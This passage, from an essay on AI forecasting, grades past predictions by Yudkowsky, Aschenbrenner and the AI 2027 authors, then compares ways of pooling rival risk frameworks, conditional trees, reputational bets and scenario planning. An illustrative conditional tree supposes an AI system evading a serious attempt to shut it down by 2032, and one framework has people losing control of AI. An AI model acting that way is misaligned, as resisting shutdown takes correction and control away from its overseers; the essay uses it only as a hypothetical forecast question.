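Yudkowsky, who founded the institute on Sempere's list, has one well-known forecast that has resolved. In late 2021 he and Paul Christiano, who expected more gradual progress, looked for a near-term question they disagreed on and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave about 8 percent. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

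Yudkowsky did better, but neither forecaster expected what happened. Their squared errors were about 0.71 and 0.85, while a 50 percent forecast would have scored 0.25. Yudkowsky gave the outcome twice the probability that the other forecaster did, so someone who was evenly split between them should now be about 67 percent sure that Yudkowsky was the better guide to this kind of question.

It is less clear that his theory deserves the credit. Belief in sudden jumps is some reason to give an early gold medal a higher probability, but it doesn't imply a figure of 16 percent, and gradual progress can also be fast. The question is a better test of the two men's expectations about AI's progress in mathematics than of whether AI will improve itself explosively or seek power. Christiano's 8 percent was also very close to the 8.6 percent that the tournament's experts gave in 2022, so his theory of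 gradual progress doesn't seem to have made his forecast unusually inaccurate.

People have used the same medal to support several conclusions. It appears in the tournament's results and in the comparison of Yudkowsky with Christiano. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also cites the superforecasters' 2.3 percent forecast as evidence that progress keeps surprising experts. A reader who sees all three may mistake one event for several pieces of evidence.

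The supplement declines to predict when dangerous AI will arrive. It compares its authors to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned about nuclear weapons in 1939 but couldn't have said that the first would be ready in six years. This defence is fair, because someone can know that a thing is possible without knowing when it will happen. But a theory that doesn't predict dates can't gain support when AI arrives early. Other people's mistakes about timing show that their forecasts were poor, but they aren't evidence about whether a superhuman machine would be lethal.

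*If Anyone Builds It* also points out that Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI from 2049 to 2037 and then to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, a mid-2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the Metaculus median in February 2026 as 2033. The definitions may differ slightly, but the date seems to have stayed about the same through three more years of rapid progress.

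### Aschenbrenner's essay

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a framework on which Sempere had reserved judgement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", that AI would then accelerate its own development, and that governments would treat it as a matter of national security. The scorecard rates three of his major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open, and two as too early to grade.

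Most of the successful forecasts extrapolated existing trends. Aschenbrenner expected computing power and algorithms each to contribute half an order of magnitude a year, which together means tenfold annual growth in effective compute. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to 2025. Much of that period was already over when he wrote, so he deserves more credit for reading the trend correctly than for predicting it. He also expected a huge rise in investment, and the actual rise exceeded his projections.

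The third success is more debatable. Aschenbrenner predicted that models would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and the scorecard cites a result of about 83 percent on a benchmark of professional tasks. Whether that amounts to outpacing a graduate depends on how much of a job consists of well-defined tasks, so a sceptic could call the prediction unresolved.

Aschenbrenner's failed prediction was that open models, which anyone can download, would fade as leading American companies kept their methods secret. The scorecard puts Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 only three to six months behind the leaders. A reader objected that the gap was larger and that investors clearly believed in the leaders' advantage. The scorecard's author conceded that whether open models would fade and whether the leaders have a lasting advantage are separate questions, and that only the first was clearly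 settled. He had also said he would change his verdict if the gap stayed above about 18 months for two generations of models.

None of the results so far tests the intelligence explosion, on which Aschenbrenner's most important conclusions depend. The author acknowledges that scorecards favour numerical claims because these are easier to grade. He also discloses that he runs a website that tracks the predictions and that an AI system did much of the research and drafting.

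### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it attached numbers and dates to a story. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed scenario gives people specific hypotheses to check, even if each one is unlikely.

The authors graded their 2025 predictions early in 2026.

| Subject | Scenario | Outcome |
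|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, the AI Futures Project estimated that the scenario's numerical measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, events the scenario placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65) and happen in December 2027. Events placed at the end of 2027 would happen in the middle of 2029. The project expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay events further.

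The 65 percent figure depends on several choices. It is an average across categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. The authors preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than AI's abilities. Their grade for time horizons could be either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace. The higher value uses a central path from their model, and the lower one uses their published graph, which contained an error but was the only one of the two that readers could see in April 2025.

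*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, graded AI 2027's SWE-bench prediction more generously than the forecasters themselves did. It called the prediction "remarkably close", citing scores of 80 percent for a model in August and 82 percent for another in September. The forecasters had used 74.5 percent for the August model. The higher scores probably allow a model several attempts at each problem, since Epoch AI's best score for the whole year was 80.9 percent. From a starting point of 72 percent, AI made about a fifth of the predicted gain by the forecasters' figure and about three-fifths by the review's August figure.

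The authors considered most of their qualitative predictions on pace. Agents for personal errands appeared but didn't catch on, while coding agents became a large business. The authors admitted that some successes were easy. For example, they predicted that a company would train its model to follow a written document of goals and rules, which was already happening when they published the scenario. Critics noted that the mid-2025 predictions were made only about four months ahead. Statements such as "agents are impressive in theory but unreliable in practice" would be hard to mark wrong in almost any year.

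The prediction closest to the forecasters' theory was about how much AI speeds up AI research. They graded it as behind pace, mainly because they had come to think the speed-up in early 2025 was smaller than they had assumed. The scenario had the speed-up reaching 1.9 times by the end of 2026. METR's later study of Anthropic also gave a figure of 1.9, though for a slightly different quantity, so the grade for this prediction could have gone from among the worst to among the best within a year.

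One reader described *AI 2027* as two stories. In the first, which runs until early 2027, AI improves much as many people expected. In the second, it rapidly transforms the economy. Success with the first part doesn't confirm the second, because someone who expects progress to stay gradual could have made most of the same predictions for 2025. Lifland thinks careful observers will find evidence to distinguish these views before AI reaches human level. But the authors wrote that they probably wouldn't be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether the rapid phase would begin in 2027.

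Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander, who helped write the newer scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo got everything right, then lists exceptions. The US limited chip exports to China in late 2022, though he predicted mid-2024. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy that same year, though he predicted 2025, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected didn't arrive. The record is still impressive for a five-year forecast, but judging how impressive would require counting the similar essays from 2021 that turned out badly, which people rarely remember.

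### A test for normal technology

Sempere's list leaves out the framework of Narayanan and Kapoor, who made at least one testable prediction, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* comes close to testing this, though its questions cover many subjects besides elections. In July 2026 it found several models statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

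In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) disputes how much this shows. On some questions, ForecastBench gives each AI the current price from a prediction market, so a system can do well by repeating it. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions of this kind, 442 had scored worse than the price they received and none had clearly beaten it, nor had the superforecasters' median. On either account, AI has roughly reached the human level without meaningfully exceeding it, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. We would also see this if AI were on its way past the human level.

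Their broader claim, that AI is a normal technology, is harder to refute. AI companies' revenue grew much faster than even enthusiastic forecasters expected, but Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that sales aren't the same as a transformed economy. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so an impact of that size would fit their framework well. In the 2026 survey of the expert panel, the average expert gave a 35 percent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to electricity's, and another 35 percent chance that it would be larger, on the scale of agriculture or the rise of humans. Only the larger impact would clearly contradict their claim, and it might take until 2040 to find out whether it happens.

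## Methods for combining frameworks and putting them to the test

A forecaster who takes several frameworks seriously still has to reach an estimate, or at least a decision. Suppose she has two frameworks, with invented probabilities for each. According to the first, AI will speed up its own development until people lose control of it, and the chance of catastrophe this century is 30 percent. According to the second, AI is a normal technology and the chance is 0.1 percent. She can combine the two estimates with a formula, look for events that would favour one framework over the other, or plan for both without settling on a number.

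### Two pooling rules

The simplest formula is a weighted average of the probabilities. If *w* is the weight on the first framework,

pooled probability = *w* × p₁ + (1 − *w*) × p₂.

With equal weights this comes to 15 percent. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 30 percent is about 0.43 to 1, and 0.1 percent is about 0.001 to 1. The rule is

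pooled odds = odds₁^*w* × odds₂^(1 − *w*).

With equal weights, this is the square root of the product of the two odds, or about 0.02 to 1, a probability of about 2 percent.

| Weight on the first framework | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 7.6% | 0.45% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 0.18% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.11% |

The rule for combining frameworks can matter as much as the weight each one gets. Someone who gives the first framework a tenth of the weight and uses the averaging rule ends up more worried than someone who gives it half the weight and uses the odds rule.

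A weighted average of the frameworks' probabilities is correct if exactly one framework is right and each framework's weight is the chance that it is the right one. For example, two surveyors might inspect a flat, with one putting the chance that it will collapse tonight at 50 percent and the other at one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of their odds gives a chance of about one in three million, which seems safe enough to sleep there. But if exactly one surveyor is right, and each is equally likely to be, the chance of a collapse is 25 percent.

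The geometric mean makes more sense when several people estimate the same thing using everything they know. People who misjudge a small probability are often off by some multiple. If the true chance is 1 percent and two people say 10 percent and 0.1 percent, the geometric mean of their estimates is about 1 percent, while the average is about 5 percent. In two large comparisons, the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the average or the median. But both comparisons pooled people's overall opinions rather than theories that contradict one another.

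Some people prefer the average even for opinions. *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses the example of someone who knows nothing about a subject, hears 1 percent from one expert and 10 percent from another, and can't tell which to trust. The geometric mean gives 3.2 percent and the average gives 5.5 percent.

Defenders of the geometric mean reply that it gives the same answer whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose the forecaster, still using equal weights, sees evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Her geometric mean rises to 17 percent either way. Her average rises to 64 percent if she pools first, but only to 41 percent if she updates each framework first.

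The 41 percent is wrong, however, because she did not update the weights. The evidence was 3.7 times as likely under the first framework as under the second, so the first framework's weight should rise from 50 to 79 percent, which makes the average 64 percent as well. The geometric mean stays consistent only if the weights stay fixed even when one framework predicts the evidence better than another. That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to test frameworks.

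The best way to pool forecasts also depends on why the forecasters disagree. In their study of 25-year forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues compared plain averaging with a more elaborate method that starts from the base rate and uses each forecaster's distance from it to estimate how much separate information the group has. With enough forecasts, the elaborate method did best over five and ten years, but plain averaging was slightly better over 25. Their explanation is that forecasters knew different things about the near future, while their disagreements about the distant future were mostly noise.

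For two frameworks that can't both be true, the average is the better rule, but it depends almost entirely on the higher number. If the second framework implied 0.0001 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the equal-weight average would still be 15 percent, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.07 percent. Anyone who gets a frightening theory included with a substantial weight can therefore raise the average a lot, so the weights need a good justification.

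### Where the weights come from

The average under equal weights depends on how the forecaster counts the frameworks. Suppose she splits the second one into three versions, one each for firms, regulators and workers as the main reason that AI spreads slowly. All three give 0.1 percent. With equal weights on the four frameworks, the average falls from 15 percent to 7.6 percent, although she has learned nothing new.

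A forecaster could base the weights on track records. Sarma and colleagues note that giving more weight to people with good records can make pooled forecasts much more accurate, but that nobody has worked out how to do this for questions that take decades to resolve. They cite an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most and were still underestimating it in the second year, while machine learning researchers had improved by then. This is a good reason to give the researchers more weight on next year's test scores, but a much weaker reason to adopt their views on catastrophe.

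Another possibility is to judge the arguments. Thomas Larsen had argued against deferring to superforecasters, and one person told him that he was partly using his own beliefs to dismiss theirs. Larsen agreed but denied that this was circular, because one good reason to defer to people is that they make correct arguments, and he has to judge that for himself. He is right that he can't avoid making that judgment. But it means that two people with different frameworks will often choose different weights, and pooling won't make them agree.

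The forecaster should also keep some weight for theories that nobody has thought of yet, though she would have to guess what risk they imply.

### Linking near-term signs to distant outcomes

It would be better to set the weights according to how events turn out. To do this, a forecaster needs questions that will resolve soon and that bear on the distant outcome. One tool is the conditional pair, two questions about how likely an outcome is if another event happens and if it doesn't. *Metaculus introduces new conditional pair forecast questions* gives an example in which the outcome is a decline in Alphabet, which owns Google, and the event is Microsoft's search engine Bing having at least 5 percent of the market in March 2024.

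Such pairs can reveal disagreements that single forecasts hide. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, one forecaster in 1997 gives North Korea's government a 20 percent chance of surviving for ten years, and a 90 percent chance of getting a nuclear weapon if it does. Another gives it a 90 percent chance of surviving and a 20 percent chance of getting the weapon if it does. Both put the chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea by 2007 at 18 percent. Once the government had survived, the first forecaster should have moved to 90 percent and the second only to 20.

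Several linked questions form a conditional tree. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether experts could use such trees to produce useful questions about AI risk. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. The final question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus then invited the public to forecast this question, the four near-term questions that were most informative in the study, and a conditional pair for each of the four.

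Here is an imaginary tree with three questions. The forecaster gives a 40 percent chance that AI will do most AI research by 2028. If it does, she gives a 50 percent chance that by 2032 an AI system will evade a serious attempt to shut it down, and otherwise 10 percent. The overall chance of such an escape is

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26 percent.

She puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent if there has been an escape and 2 percent if there hasn't, so her total is

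0.26 × 0.20 + 0.74 × 0.02 ≈ 6.7 percent.

If AI does most AI research by 2028, her estimate should rise to 11 percent, and if it doesn't, her estimate should fall to 3.8. She has committed herself to both figures in advance. (The sum assumes that automated research affects the risk only by making an escape more likely.)

Other people can use the same tree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking someone else's structure and filling in your own probabilities, since correcting a flawed model is much easier than building one. A sceptic who changes only the first answer, from 40 percent to 5 percent, gets a total of 4.2 percent. If she instead changes only the last step, to 5 percent after an escape and 0.1 percent without one, she gets 1.4 percent. So she and the forecaster should spend most of their time discussing what would follow an escape.

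The method works less well when people don't think in the same terms. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology may care mainly about how firms adopt it and have no settled view on what automated research would imply. The debates between sceptics and concerned forecasters produced no near-term question whose answer would do much to reduce their disagreement. Forecasters who use large trees also risk the error that Tetlock's foxes made, because every branch seems more plausible once someone has described it.

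### A bet between two frameworks

Rival schools make what Tetlock and colleagues call a reputational bet when they publish their conditional forecasts and agree what each result would mean. Their example comes from their own field, where some scholars think long-range political forecasting is futile and others think it sometimes works. Suppose the first school sees a 10 percent chance that a study designed by both sides will find a clear advantage for experts on forecasts more than 25 years ahead, and the second school sees a 50 percent chance. If the study finds that advantage, the odds in favour of the second school rise fivefold. Someone who began evenly split should then be 83 percent sure that the second school is right, compared with 36 percent if the study finds no clear advantage.

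Before the study, each side has to explain the other's view in a way the other accepts, and both agree to limit the excuses they can make afterwards. Each side can nominate hard but fair questions for the other, so that neither chooses questions that suit it.

Supporters of the forecaster's two AI frameworks could make a bet of this kind on how fast an index of AI capabilities rises in 2028 compared with 2026. Each side would state its probabilities now. The likelihood ratio is the first framework's probability divided by the second's. The last column gives the average of 30 percent and 0.1 percent, weighted by the new weights.

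| Pace in 2028 | First framework | Second framework | Likelihood ratio | Weight on the first, starting at 50% | Weight on the first, starting at 20% | Pooled risk, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least twice as fast | 50% | 5% | 10 | 91% | 71% | 27% |
| Faster, or the same | 35% | 45% | 0.78 | 44% | 16% | 13% |
| Slower | 15% | 50% | 0.3 | 23% | 7% | 7% |

People don't have to agree on the starting weights. If one person starts at 20 percent and another at 50, they will still disagree afterwards, but both will have moved in the same direction by an agreed factor.

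The bet tests speed but not the first framework's claim about danger. The forecaster might add a third framework, in which AI speeds up its own development but people stay in control, with a risk of 0.1 percent. If she gives 25 percent of the weight to each of the fast frameworks and 50 percent to normal technology, her pooled risk is 7.6 percent. If the pace then doubles, both fast frameworks gain weight equally and the pooled risk rises only to 14 percent. To tell the two fast frameworks apart, she would need a second bet, on how AI systems behave.

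Very confident predictions also make for extreme bets. In another of Tetlock and colleagues' examples, the sceptical school expects experts' advantage to be zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other school expects 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If both predictions are normal distributions, a result of 0.4 would favour the second school by about 800 to one. Hardly anyone should change their views that much because of one study, which might have an unnoticed flaw. The parties should therefore cap the ratio or agree to repeat the study.

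Losers can still refuse to honour a bet, so Tetlock and colleagues suggest a scorecard based on the ideas of the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. He saw a research programme as a core of central beliefs surrounded by additional assumptions that supporters can adjust when a prediction fails. Reviewers would grade each side on "Threat Deflection", meaning how strongly it dismisses unwelcome results, and "Generativity", meaning whether its response leads to new testable hypotheses. A side fails if it backs out of a bet without a testable reason.

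Suppose AI progress slows in 2028 and supporters of the first framework blame a shortage of chips. That is Threat Deflection, but it earns credit for Generativity if they also predict that progress will speed up at whichever developers get more chips, and by how much. If they predict only that progress will speed up later, they score badly. Tetlock and colleagues admit that the grades are partly subjective, since one reviewer may see dogmatism where another sees a reasonable defence, but they expect the extreme cases to be obvious.

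### Scenarios and probabilities

These methods all produce probabilities. But in an April 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use forecasts mainly to build scenarios, then prepare for those that are plausible, serious and neglected. They point out that military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

They also advise against averaging forecasts based on different theories of how technology develops. They describe three broad camps: "scaling maximalists" expect more computation to produce AGI by the early 2030s, "paradigm shift advocates" think it will take new methods and perhaps until the 2050s or later, and economic skeptics expect slow effects whenever the technology arrives. If a planner split evenly between 2030 and 2055 averaged the two dates, the result would be about 2042, which neither camp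 expects. A policy timed for that year would be about 12 years late or 13 years early.

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems are useful in every scenario. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if AGI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it isn't. They think security measures should take effect as soon as a system shows a dangerous ability, but that labour policy can wait for visible effects if governments have already built the means to support people who lose their jobs.

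They also want governments to choose signs in advance that would make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against tying automatic responses to these signs, because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without any dramatic change in policy. However, a government that commits to nothing can reassess indefinitely, much as a school of thought can explain away a failed prediction. A sensible compromise would be to commit to a public review by a fixed date and leave the response open.

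Scenario planners still need probabilities. Calling a scenario plausible is already a rough judgement of how likely it is. A precaution with serious drawbacks is worth taking only if the risk is above some threshold, so a planner has to judge whether it is. She also has to choose a policy when one scenario calls for strict rules and another for none. Sarma and colleagues recognise that concern about catastrophe can justify almost any precaution if nobody considers its drawbacks. Their scenarios are also incomplete, since they mostly assume that investment and progress will continue and don't develop a long stagnation in detail.

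Scenario planning and forecasting can work together. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Tetlock to write several scenarios and then find clusters of short-term questions that give "early, forecastable indications of which envisioned future is likely to emerge". This lets planners consider a range of scenarios while giving forecasters questions they can be scored on.

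Sarma and colleagues would also like forecasters to estimate how the outcome changes under different policies, because officials can't decide what to do from a single figure such as 20 percent. But such conditional forecasts are easy to misread. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous, with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, or fairly safe, with a 1 percent risk. A strict law would halve the risk in either case. Governments pass the law 80 percent of the time if AI is very dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it is fairly safe. An accurate forecaster will then give a 9 percent chance of catastrophe if the law passes and 4.5 percent if it doesn't. The law appears to double the risk, even though it halves it, because governments tend to pass it when AI is very dangerous.

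### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some critics think it is a mistake to ask for a single probability. They prefer imprecise probabilities, which are ranges or sets of probabilities, none of which is treated as the best estimate. This differs from having a single wide distribution. A forecaster whose dates for AGI run from 2028 to 2090 may still have a median of 2041, which means she thinks 2041 is a better median than 2046. A forecaster who uses imprecise probabilities would include both medians if she had no good reason to prefer one, though she might still rule out a median of 2060.

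The argument for ranges is that an intuition is only as reliable as the process that produced it, and nobody gets the repeated feedback about AGI that forecasters get on short-term questions. A good record on those questions therefore doesn't show that someone can be equally precise about AGI. A related worry is that people may not understand the situation well enough to assign probabilities at all. A poker player who doesn't know the rules, for example, would do better to learn them than to estimate the chance that her opponent has a flush.

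The main objection to giving a range is that it may not be enough to decide what to do. Suppose a forecaster doesn't pool her two frameworks and puts the risk between 0.1 and 30 percent. She can support a precaution that is worth taking if the risk is above 0.05 percent, because her whole range is above that. But another precaution may be worth taking only if the risk is above 2 percent, which falls inside her range, so she can't tell whether it is justified. She could decide to take only precautions that are justified across the whole range, but that favours doing nothing. She could go by the worst case, but then the most alarming framework determines her decision, which she wanted to avoid. If she picks a number in between, she is back to using a single probability.

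The ends of the range also need justification, and 0.1 percent is no easier to defend as a lower limit than as an estimate. Still, with a range, unlike a pooled figure of 15 percent, readers can see which decisions depend on the choice of framework.

### Arguing from one view and acting on several

The person who told Larsen that he was relying on his own beliefs also suggested that people should build their own model of AI and argue from it, but that their actions should at least partly reflect the views of others. Open Philanthropy has done something similar by dividing its grants between several worldviews, instead of choosing one set of probabilities and funding whatever looks best under it.

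One advantage of publishing both the estimate from a forecaster's own model and the estimate she acts on is that other people can see what her model implies. Suppose her model gives 60 percent, everyone else says 10 percent, and she weights the two equally and acts on 35 percent. If she publishes only the 35 percent, a reader who averages it with everyone else's 10 percent gets 22.5 percent, which counts the others' views twice. If she publishes both figures, the reader can start from the 60 percent.

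The advice only partly answers Larsen's objections to deference. People would still argue for what they believe, so the community would probably keep producing new ideas. But someone has to decide whose views to include in the wider range.

Arguing from one's own model may also produce less variety than expected, because people who read the same essays can build the same mistake into their models. The person who made the proposal raised this problem, and was also unsure how far people should act on their own models. In the example above, equal weights led to an estimate of 35 percent, but the estimate would have been 20 percent if the forecaster had given her own model a weight of 20 percent, and 50 percent if she had given it a weight of 80 percent.
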